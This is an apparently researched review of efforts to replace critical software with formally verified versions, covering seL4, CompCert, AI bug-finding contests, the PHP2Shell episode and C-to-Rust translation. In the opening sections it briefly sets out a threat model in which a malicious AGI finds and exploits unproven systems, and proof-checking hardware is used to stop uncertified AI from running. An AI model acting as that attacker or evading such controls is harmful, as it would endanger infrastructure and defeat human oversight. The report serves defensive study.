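# Upgrading critical software and infrastructure to formally verified versions

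## The proposal to rebuild critical software with proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or device meets a stated specification for every input the proof covers. Most programmers rely instead on testing, which checks only a sample of inputs. Proofs have long been used in chip design and in a few pieces of critical software, but their cost has kept them out of nearly everything else. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the organization Beneficial AI Research, argued that powerful AI will make unproven software too dangerous to depend on, and will also make proofs cheap enough to replace that software with verified versions. Others would prove only small critical components, or would put the effort into patching bugs and translating old code into languages that rule out memory errors. The two sides disagree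 about what a proof costs, what it covers, and whether a weaker method would be enough.

### Specification, proof and checker

Take a function that receives two whole numbers, x and y, and returns the larger. Prevosto, in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, a guide to a language for specifying C programs, uses it as a first example. The code fits on one line: if x is greater than y, return x; otherwise return y. The specification is a separate statement, in a formal language, of what the result must satisfy. A natural first attempt has one clause:

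result ≥ x and result ≥ y

This misses the intention. A program that ignores its inputs and always returns the largest representable integer (2,147,483,647 with 32-bit integers) satisfies the clause for every x and y, and the proof is trivial. A second clause excludes that program:

result = x or result = y

The proof that the one-line program meets both clauses has two cases. If x is greater than y, the program returns x, which is at least as large as both inputs and equals one of them. If not, it returns y, and the same holds. This argument covers all 2^64 pairs of 32-bit integers, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

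Anyone can check this proof by eye, but proofs about real software are far too long for that. Engineers instead write them in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, where a small program called the proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean is called the trusted base. For the function above, it includes the two clauses, the checker, the mathematical description of how C behaves, the compiler and the processor. It does not include whoever found the proof, and the 2023 proposal depends on this.

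Even with the two clauses, the specification is incomplete. Prevosto explains that a C function may change any memory it can access unless its specification forbids this, so a function could return the correct maximum and also overwrite something else. Another example in the tutorial is a routine that should put two stored numbers in increasing order. If the specification requires only that the first end up no larger than the second, code that sets both to zero satisfies it. Prevosto expects specifications to usually be partial in practice.

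### The case made in 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro treat the abilities of 2023's language models as a lower bound and expect every artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches human experts across the board, to hack as well as the best human hackers. Testing is a poor defense against such an attacker because a test can reveal a flaw but cannot show that none remains. A proof is a better defense because no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.

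Recent events support the premise about hacking. Galois reports in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in a single month of 2026 with the help of AI models, including Claude Mythos. That was more than it had fixed in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers also used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the Monterrey area's water infrastructure, which serves more than five million people. Galois sells formal verification and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the premise does not depend on its case for formal verification.

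The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, so finding one means searching through candidate strings, whose number grows exponentially with length. Checking a proof takes time proportional to its length. The checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro expected machine learning to do for proof search what it had done for chess and Go, especially if the AI first splits a proof into parts. Searching separately for two parts of length 20 means looking through about 2^20 + 2^20 strings (about two million), while searching for both together means looking through 2^40 (about a trillion).

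In 2023 the proposal's best evidence was a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of Metamath theorems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% within a year. For "vericoding", in which AI generates formally verified code, the success rates were 82% in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

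This asymmetry leads to a division of labor. AI may discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof, while people remain responsible for the specification, with AI assistance, and for the checker. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote the code, because the checker rejects bad proofs.

The proposal's weak point is the specification. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Peter McCluskey's review of the paper, one reader pointed out that if an AI also translates "no-one can fly this plane into a building" into formal mathematics, people have to trust the AI's translation. Omohundro replied that coarse guardrails would still help a great deal and that programmers can reuse them everywhere, such as rules against out-of-bounds memory access, race conditions and exposure of private information. His reply is persuasive for software but much less so for planes.

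Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies for enforcement on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Software arrives with a proof of its properties, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the software. An operating system could record which proofs it had checked, so each program would need checking only once. Provably compliant hardware applies the same principle to physical devices, such as a graphics processor (GPU) that runs only code with a proof, or a lock that opens only for the correct key. In their bioterrorism example, an attacker is blocked at every stage because the design AI will not produce the pathogen, the GPU will not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesizer will not start and the drone will not fly.

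They also set priorities, with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make those GPUs, and the factories' supply chains. The expense hardly deters them, and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion when the world economy is $105 trillion a year.

The call to rewrite existing software with proofs is less prominent in the paper than its later reputation suggests, and it is spread across several passages. One, on cybersecurity, mentions the embarrassing flaws that keep turning up in basic components such as the ssh remote-login tool, and says it is easy to specify that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. Another calls for critical infrastructure to consist of provably compliant hardware controlled by proof-carrying code, and notes that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorized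 launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A third proposes operating systems that are themselves proof-carrying code. The thirteen challenge problems at the end include automated verification and benchmarks for it, but verified rewrites are not a separate item.

A year later, in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) stated the goal outright. They expected AI to rapidly replace "today's flawed and insecure codebase" with provably correct versions, and sketched a scenario in which this started in 2025 and the world's software vulnerabilities soon disappeared. The Firefox numbers show that software was still far from this in 2026.

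### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro claim more than that proofs are useful. They argue that a system without a safety proof is a system that somebody can break. The argument runs as follows:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. (A model here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold, and the logic is first-order, the standard kind.)
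2. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in at least one model.
3. Even the largest computers have finitely many states, so there must be an actual way to violate the property.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will exploit it.
5. Humanity therefore needs a technological base for which a safety proof exists.

The second step is sound, but the third has a problem because the real machine is only one of the structures that satisfy the axioms. If the axioms leave anything unspecified, the property can hold on the real machine and still fail in another structure. The machine's finiteness solves this only if the axioms describe it completely, down to each state and transition. In that case Gödel's theorem is unnecessary, because one could list and check every reachable state, and the finished list would either prove the property or show a violation.

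Reasoning about all finite machines at once doesn't help either. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) implies that no proof system can capture every statement that is true in all finite structures. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this to AI safety. Checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle but can be intractable, and no algorithm can certify safety across every finite configuration. Omohundro gave a fair answer to the related worry about the halting problem in the comments under Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design the ones they need so that verification succeeds.

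Model checking is a technique for exhaustive checking, but it is limited by "state explosion", which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn et al., 2023) describes. *Formal System Modeling* (Tripakis, 2019) illustrates the scale of the problem. A circuit with 10 one-bit memory elements has 1,024 states, which is easy to check. A program with three 32-bit integers has 2^96 states. Sixteen such integers take up 512 bits and have 2^512 states, or about 10^154, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The innermost cache of one ordinary processor core holds about a thousand times as many bits as those sixteen integers.

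A clever proof can avoid the enumeration, as the two-case proof did for the larger-of-two function. But the completeness theorem puts no limit on the length of the shortest proof. A true property may have only proofs too long for any computer to write down, so a failed search does not show whether an attack exists. Attackers also have to search. A violation always exists for a 256-bit encryption key, since anyone could in principle guess it, but people rely on such keys because nobody can work through 2^256 guesses. McCluskey finds the argument reasonable only if the properties are exactly the ones people need and the search for proofs has unlimited computing power. A missing proof does not indicate danger if the properties are too strict, and a proof does not indicate safety if they are too loose.

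Other attacks fall outside the model. Software proofs usually assume that memory keeps what the program last wrote to it. In the Rowhammer attack, which Omohundro himself raises in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro, a program accesses rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighboring rows. An attacker can use this to steal a secret key while every theorem about the victim's code remains true. So a proof rules out every attack that the model can express, which is a great deal, but the lack of a proof does not show that a usable attack exists.

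### Can anyone model physical infrastructure?

Dickson takes this last point much further, arguing that proofs apply to symbol systems, and that power stations, drones and human bodies are not symbol systems. Dickson's central example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the descent to Mars or about a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

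Proofs about biology look even harder. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about harmful DNA would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. I think this debate also underrates a more mundane problem. Even with a flawless proof about a machine, an inspector must still establish that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

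Some of this criticism addresses claims the proponents did not make. A reader of Dickson's post objected that they never proposed to simulate human bodies; they want, for example, synthesizers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which is a far narrower property. Omohundro replied in the comments that the fundamental laws of everyday physics are known and formal, and that each engineering discipline has working models that rest on them. He added that the aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attack, not to predict everything that happens around it. Similar doubts came up under Goldhaber and Omohundro's own post, where Omohundro answered that a verifier only has to bound a system's behavior and that any security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers.

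The first part of the reply is weaker. Another commenter objected that nobody derives the behavior of freezing water from quantum field theory alone, and that engineers bridge the levels with measurements and generous safety margins. In a bet that tests the matter on a small scale, Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would produce at least three physical copies of a mechanical lock formally proven to be unpickable by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of meeting that deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

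Most of the objection does not apply to software, and the critics largely agree. Dickson wants code verification to continue for the systems that run power plants and water treatment, and Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. A commenter in the Dickson thread argued that foreseeable techniques could prove that a program withstands attack, because the proof concerns that program's own behavior. To prove that the program will never harm anything else, say by triggering an unknown bug in a database server across the internet, one would need a description of everything else. Rebuilding infrastructure mostly requires proofs about a program's own behavior.

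### The economic case

Later arguments for verified software don't rely on Gödel or a superintelligent adversary. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than that of the proofs that would remove them, partly because users, not developers, bear the damage. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel by hand took about half a person-day of proof work per line of code. If AI writes the proofs, they could cost less than the bugs.

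AI also increases the demand for verification, since somebody must otherwise review all the code it generates. Kleppmann regards proof writing as one of the best uses for language models because hallucinations do little harm there. If a proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. He forecast that verification would go mainstream in the foreseeable future, that the hard part would become writing the right specification, and that culture would soon limit adoption more than technology.

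Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, makes a similar forecast in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) and proposes rebuilding the software stack layer by layer, starting with cryptography because everything else depends on it. The other targets are core libraries for data structures and compression, storage engines such as SQLite, the parsers and protocol code that handle every message, and compilers and runtimes. In the first phase, already under way, people use Lean to verify existing code. De Moura's early example is an AI's conversion of the zlib compression library. In the second phase, they would rebuild the stack in Lean, with proofs from the start.

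Two features of the plan address problems that the 2023 paper left open. A person and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent, which makes specification easier. A kernel of a few thousand lines checks every proof, which keeps the trusted base small. Independent reimplementations cross-check the kernel, and no AI vendor controls it. De Moura also expects verified components to fit together by construction, but they do so only as far as they share a specification. For example, two libraries with different definitions of a valid certificate can both have correct proofs and still fail when used together.

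Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, this one puts common libraries before missile silos. It requires no new hardware or global standard. A verified cryptographic library is useful to the first company that installs it, even if nobody ever verifies anything else.

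## What experts verified by hand, and what it cost

De Moura's plan starts with small shared libraries and then moves through the whole software stack. A more cautious view is that only the first step is worth the effort, and that proof suits components that are small, rarely change, and that everything else depends on.

An operating-system kernel is the clearest case because it runs with full control of the hardware. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) points out that any single bug in a kernel can do arbitrary damage. A proof about the kernel helps every program on the machine, while a proof about one application protects only that application, and a flaw in the kernel can undo even that protection.

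*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay for funders of security work, arrives at the same targets by estimating proof effort. The limited data suggest that effort grows with the square of the amount of code, so a program ten times as long would take 100 times the work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines, and its developers thought they could repeat the proof in 8 person-years. On that basis, Linux, with 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years. The original seL4 proof took longer, and at that rate a 100,000-line program would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. The essay therefore recommends verifying widely used code of under 200,000 lines, such as the SQLite database (156,000), the libcurl transfer library (149,000) and the zlib compression library (55,000).

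The square law rests on very little data, and its starting point is a single project. It probably fits kernels better than other software, because almost any function in a kernel can change data that the others rely on. If engineers can divide a program into parts with narrow interfaces and prove each part separately, the cost should grow more slowly.

### seL4, from specification to machine code

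seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that isolates other programs from one another. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that grants that particular right.

In 2009 an Australian team finished a machine-checked proof of the kernel's functional correctness, which means that the code does what its specification says. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three versions of the kernel that the proof connects:

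- The abstract specification (4,900 lines) states what each system call does but not how.
- The executable specification (13,000 lines) fixes the algorithms and data structures. A tool generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code (8,700 lines) is what runs. The team wrote it by hand to make it fast.

The proof shows that each version refines the one above it, meaning that the upper version allows everything the lower one can do. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. Code that always picks the ready thread that has waited longest refines this specification, but code that sometimes picks a blocked thread does not. Refinement also lets engineers establish many properties of the C code by proving them about the short specification.

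Most of the labor went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every system call. For example, every reference the kernel might use must point to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and had to show that every kernel operation preserves each one.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. The team later added a proof covering the machine code that the processor runs. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) explains the method. A tool translates the C code and the compiled program into a common form, and automatic solvers then prove the two equivalent, one short stretch at a time. The compiler therefore no longer has to be trusted, but the hand-written assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware still do.

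Two further theorems describe the isolation. Without authority, a program cannot change data (integrity) or learn another program's data (confidentiality). Klein, Andronick and colleagues report that proving confidentiality took about 41 person-months, much of it spent making the abstract specification deterministic. They estimate that proving it directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

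Both theorems hold only if the system's configuration matches the intended access policy and devices do not write to memory on their own. The confidentiality theorem also requires the system to switch off all interrupts except the timer's. Even then, it provides very little assurance about timing channels, through which a program infers a secret from how long something takes, because the models do not represent time. In 2021 developers were working on a proof against such leaks, but they regarded the work as a proof of concept.

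The guarantees also vary by processor. The table follows seL4's *Verified Configurations* as of 2026. The "fast path" is hand-optimized code for handling common messages.

| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine-code proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except fast path | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, not on the list |
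| 64-bit Arm | Yes | In progress | Not yet | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except fast path | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

No seL4 configuration on the list has a proof covering timing channels, startup, or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. The multicore kernel is also unverified, which is a serious gap because ordinary servers and phones have many cores. The developers' roadmap includes a verified design that would run on several cores.

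The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in its proved code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found defects in the multicore version and in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code. They are reporting on their own product, but largely the same people wrote the proved and unverified code, so skill alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

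### Twenty person-years

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, notes that it covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line verified.

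Whether this is expensive depends on the alternative. The team estimated that a second kernel would take 8 person-years with its proof, about twice the effort of an ordinary kernel with no assurance. seL4 compares better with software that must pass a demanding security certification. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) cites $362 per line for seL4 and its correctness proof, against an industry baseline of $1,000 per line for high-level certification, which gives weaker assurance.

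Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and a port to another processor. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for a null value instead. Many of these slips could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Later changes show why stability matters. Adding a system call that batched existing ones took a day to design and build, and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. A third change touched less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the proofs had passed a million lines by 2022.

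Weaker properties can take far less work to prove. NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, uses a 250,000-line program called iFACTS to predict flight paths and conflicts. The engineers concentrated on proving that iFACTS never fails with an error such as a buffer overflow or a division by zero, and the prover handled nearly 99% of the proof obligations automatically. Huang and colleagues put the effort at more than 50 person-years. The square law, scaled from seL4's actual effort, would predict 12,500 person-years. So the effort depends at least as much on what engineers prove as on the amount of code.

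### CompCert and the hunt for compiler bugs

Everything else also depends on the compiler, which can turn correct source code into faulty instructions. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Rocq that it preserves the behavior of the programs it translates. By 2016, CompCert had taken 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq.

"Preserves" has an exact meaning here. The C language sometimes allows several behaviors for one program. In the expression f() + g(), for instance, the compiler may call either function first, so if both print something, two outputs are legitimate. CompCert's theorem requires the behaviors of the compiled program to be among those of the source program:

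Beh(compiled) ⊆ Beh(source)

So if every behavior of the source meets a specification, every behavior of the compiled program does too. The developers proved this for each verified pass of the compiler and chained the results. The theorem does not make the source program correct, so a program with a faulty password check will still have one after compilation.

In 2011 Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr published an independent test of compilers using Csmith, their tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Huang and colleagues report that Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. After about six years of processor time, it had found none in the verified parts of CompCert. The bugs it did find in CompCert were in the front end,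 which was then unverified. The developers have since verified much of the front end, though preprocessing and some early simplifications remain unverified.

This is some of the best evidence that proofs work, because the testers were outsiders trying to break the compiler. Even so, most programmers have stayed with GCC and LLVM. Code from CompCert runs 10–20% slower than optimized code from GCC, and seL4's own developers prefer GCC plus a machine-code proof.

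### Moving old software onto a verified kernel

Almost nobody can afford to verify a system as large as Linux, but a verified kernel can isolate it from the rest of the system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. The program's vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

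In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), Klein, Andronick and colleagues compare the work on the helicopter to a "seismic" retrofit, which strengthens an existing building against earthquakes instead of replacing it. Engineers can first put the old Linux system, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. They can then move its functions, starting with the critical ones, into separate compartments one at a time, and give each compartment only the capabilities it needs. The team attacking the helicopter received root access (full administrative control) to part of the system, which a real intruder would first have to gain. The attack did not affect the helicopter's safety.

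This takes less work than verifying the old software because nobody has to understand what that software does. If a camera's virtual machine has no capability for the flight controller's memory and no channel for sending it commands, no code in that machine, buggy or hostile, can alter the flight controller. Showing this requires verifying 10,000 lines of kernel code and checking the configuration, but not analyzing the millions of lines inside the virtual machine.

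However, isolation does not protect a compartment that an attacker already controls, and it cannot block commands that the compartment is allowed to send. In a water plant, isolation could keep an intruder on the billing server from reaching the pumps, but it would not help if the intruder had taken over the operator's console, which controls the pumps.

ExpressOS, a research kernel that offered Android's interface, shows that isolation may need little proof. Its developers proved seven security properties, such as the separation of one application's memory from another's, but did not attempt to prove full functional correctness. The annotations came to about 2.8% of the code. The developers examined 383 known vulnerabilities and found that the design would have prevented 364. According to Huang and colleagues, users didn't adopt ExpressOS, mainly because it was incompatible with existing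 code.

### Bugs at the edges of the proofs

Distributed systems are a harder test because they run on several machines and have to cope with crashes and lost messages. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results to users. None was in the protocols, which programmers find the hardest part to get right. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as in the routines that handle the network and the disk. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

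CoCon, a system for managing submissions to academic conferences, failed in the same way. Its developers had proved that its core kept papers and reviews confidential, but a bug in the unverified web interface made privacy violations possible. Of the 32 projects that Huang and colleagues surveyed, 22 depended on some unverified element.

These failures change where engineers should look for bugs, though they don't refute the proofs. With a verified core, testers can concentrate on the interfaces and on the assumptions behind the proof, but so can attackers. A verified component improves a system's security only to the extent that the code around it is small, well tested or isolated.

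### What was in use by 2026

Huang and colleagues collected their sample of 32 deployed systems mostly in 2020 and 2021, and confirmed that 21 were still in use or under development. They conclude that feasibility is no longer in question and that the main obstacle is cost. Re-verification after a change can cost 90% less than the original proof. They add that few people who have verified a real system would go back to working without verification, although a survey of completed projects is likely to miss those who gave up. Many of the projects they first considered had ended at or soon after completion. Seven teams said an average developer would find their methods difficult.

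Cryptography suits formal verification because its functions are small and published standards already define what they should compute. HACL\* is a verified library that Mozilla has built into the cryptographic code it uses for Firefox. Its developers proved functional correctness and memory safety, so the code never reads or writes memory it should not. They also proved that secrets do not affect which branches the code takes or which memory addresses it uses, which prevents some leaks through timing. A simple cipher took about a person-week, and harder algorithms took several person-months. In one case, the proof made the developers confident enough to optimize further, and their version ran about 2.2% faster than the previous fastest one.

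Amazon has verified some of its systems more fully than others. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes a verified system that decides who may access what in Amazon's cloud. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, by Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), counts it among the verified systems in real use. For Cedar, a language in which customers write access rules, Amazon's engineers proved properties of a readable model in Lean, then ran extensive tests to check that the deployed Rust code, which has no correctness proof of its own, behaves like the model (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024).

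seL4 has been in continuous use for more than a decade. Andronick (2019), in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, described a growing number of applications around the world, while the cyber-resilience essay finds it in only a few safety-critical ones.

Besides NATS, which has run iFACTS since 2011, the survey's documented transport and power cases include the driverless shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport, a Dutch road tunnel's control system and the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The survey lists no water utility or electricity grid operator. Each system was a custom project for one safety-critical job, so these are not examples of operators replacing old code with a general-purpose verified component such as seL4.

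The closest precedent for verifying existing infrastructure software is the work done on the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In the early 1990s, analysts checked the reactor's emergency shutdown code against its specifications, procedure by procedure. The team grew from 15 people to 95, and the work took about 250 person-years. The analysts made about 2,000 comments, 40% of which led to minor changes or further checks, and found no major fault.

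## Patching and memory-safe translation as alternatives to proof

Few software projects could afford a review like Sizewell B's. Two cheaper approaches offer weaker assurance for far more software. AI can find and patch bugs in existing code, or it can translate old C code, in which memory errors are easy to make, into a language such as Rust that prevents most of them. Neither approach requires a formal specification, and both start from code already in use.

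### DARPA's bug-fixing contest

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year contest between systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organizers planted flaws, mostly modeled on past vulnerabilities, in real open-source programs such as the curl transfer tool. Over about 143 hours, the systems received either a whole codebase or a recent change to one. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch that removed it and kept the program working. Late or inaccurate answers earned less. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

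DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such vulnerabilities, of which the teams had patched 12.

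DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. In its slides, included in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, it counts every successful submission as a task, whether an input that triggers a bug, a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, so $152 is not the cost of a fixed bug. Total spending was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count. A single system might cost less per flaw, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work.

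The patches are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools the inputs that triggered the planted flaws, then had two reviewers read every patch that passed the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected 38% of the patches from one tool and 46% from the other. Some patches only suppressed the symptom, for example by capping the iterations of an endless loop. Another fixed a vulnerability in a program that unpacks archives but changed where the links inside the archive pointed. Both tools used a language model from early 2025, so current error rates are probably lower. But the rejected patches had all passed the tests, and without a specification, tests are most of the evidence a maintainer has that a patch is correct.

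### What AI has found since

The contest has ended, and by March 2026 its finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, had listed 62 discoveries of its own by February. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36.

Newer models work at a much larger scale. Firefox's 423 fixes in one month were an early sign. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

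How much patching helps depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 findable flaws, and a defender and an attacker each find 100 at random. On average they have one in common, so the defender's 100 patches leave the attacker with 99 usable flaws. If the program has only 200 findable flaws, they have 50 in common on average, and patching removes half of the attacker's flaws. Nobody knows which case is typical. Two teams with similar AI tools independently found the same PHP bug in 2026, which is weak evidence that the second case is typical.

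### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but that nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. AI helped change that. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in August 2026 with the help of an OpenAI model. Weeks later, a Google team using Google and OpenAI models independently found the two flaws that PHP eventually patched. Both were memory-safety bugs that let an attacker run code on almost any PHP server without logging in.

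The patches came out on October 21. Attack attempts had begun on October 17, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and mass activity began soon after the release, while many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP. British and EU cyber agencies had advised organizations to take systems offline. Whittaker judges that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* supports this judgment.

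OpenAI presented the episode as evidence that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. That is fair, but about two months passed between Calif's discovery and the fix, and the Google team's success shows that others could find the flaws in that time. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another vulnerability that reopened the same route after the patches.

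### Do attackers need new flaws?

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) adds that the agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, the most urgent work is to install existing updates and secure accounts. This weakens the case for translation as much as the case for proof, since neither helps an organization that keeps running its old software.

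But the statement describes past attacks. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency now wants organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

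Infrastructure operators are badly placed to patch quickly. Cybersecurity Dive notes that they often run customized equipment that makes patches hard to test, if they can patch it at all. Theori, which came third in AIxCC, had signed bug-hunting agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations. Isolating old equipment behind a verified kernel, as on the HACMS helicopter, would suit some of these operators better than fast patching.

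### Translating C into Rust

DARPA doubts that patching is enough. Its page for *TRACTOR* ("Translating All C to Rust") reports a consensus among software engineers that bug-finding tools will not solve the memory-safety problem.

A C program can compute an address and write to it, whether or not the memory there is its own. Rust's compiler keeps track of which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. The compiled program also checks, as it runs, that each array position lies inside the array. Programmers can bypass some of these rules inside blocks marked "unsafe". The traditional route from C to Rust therefore has three steps:

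1. **Mechanical conversion.** A tool such as c2rust rewrites the C code almost literally. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, a page on the firm's TRACTOR project, describes the output as unsafe and highly verbose. The memory errors come along with the code.
2. **Removal of unsafe blocks.** Someone has to recover facts that the C code leaves implicit, such as how long an array is and who must free it. For instance, a C function that receives an address and a separate length becomes a Rust function that receives a "slice", which always carries its own length.
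3. **Equivalence testing.** Testers run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

Language models can combine the first two steps. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's tool, which has a model translate one function or data structure at a time and forbids unsafe code in the result. Small wrappers, which may be unsafe, connect each new piece to the remaining C so that the partly translated program can be tested. The wrappers can be removed once all the C has been replaced.

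In 2026 TRACTOR was still a research program. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the tools for DARPA. Its second set of tests had 80 small C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. Using the better of two models, Intel's tool translated 75 of them into code that passed every test. Other groups are also working on the problem. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes one of them, a four-university team with a $5 million award.

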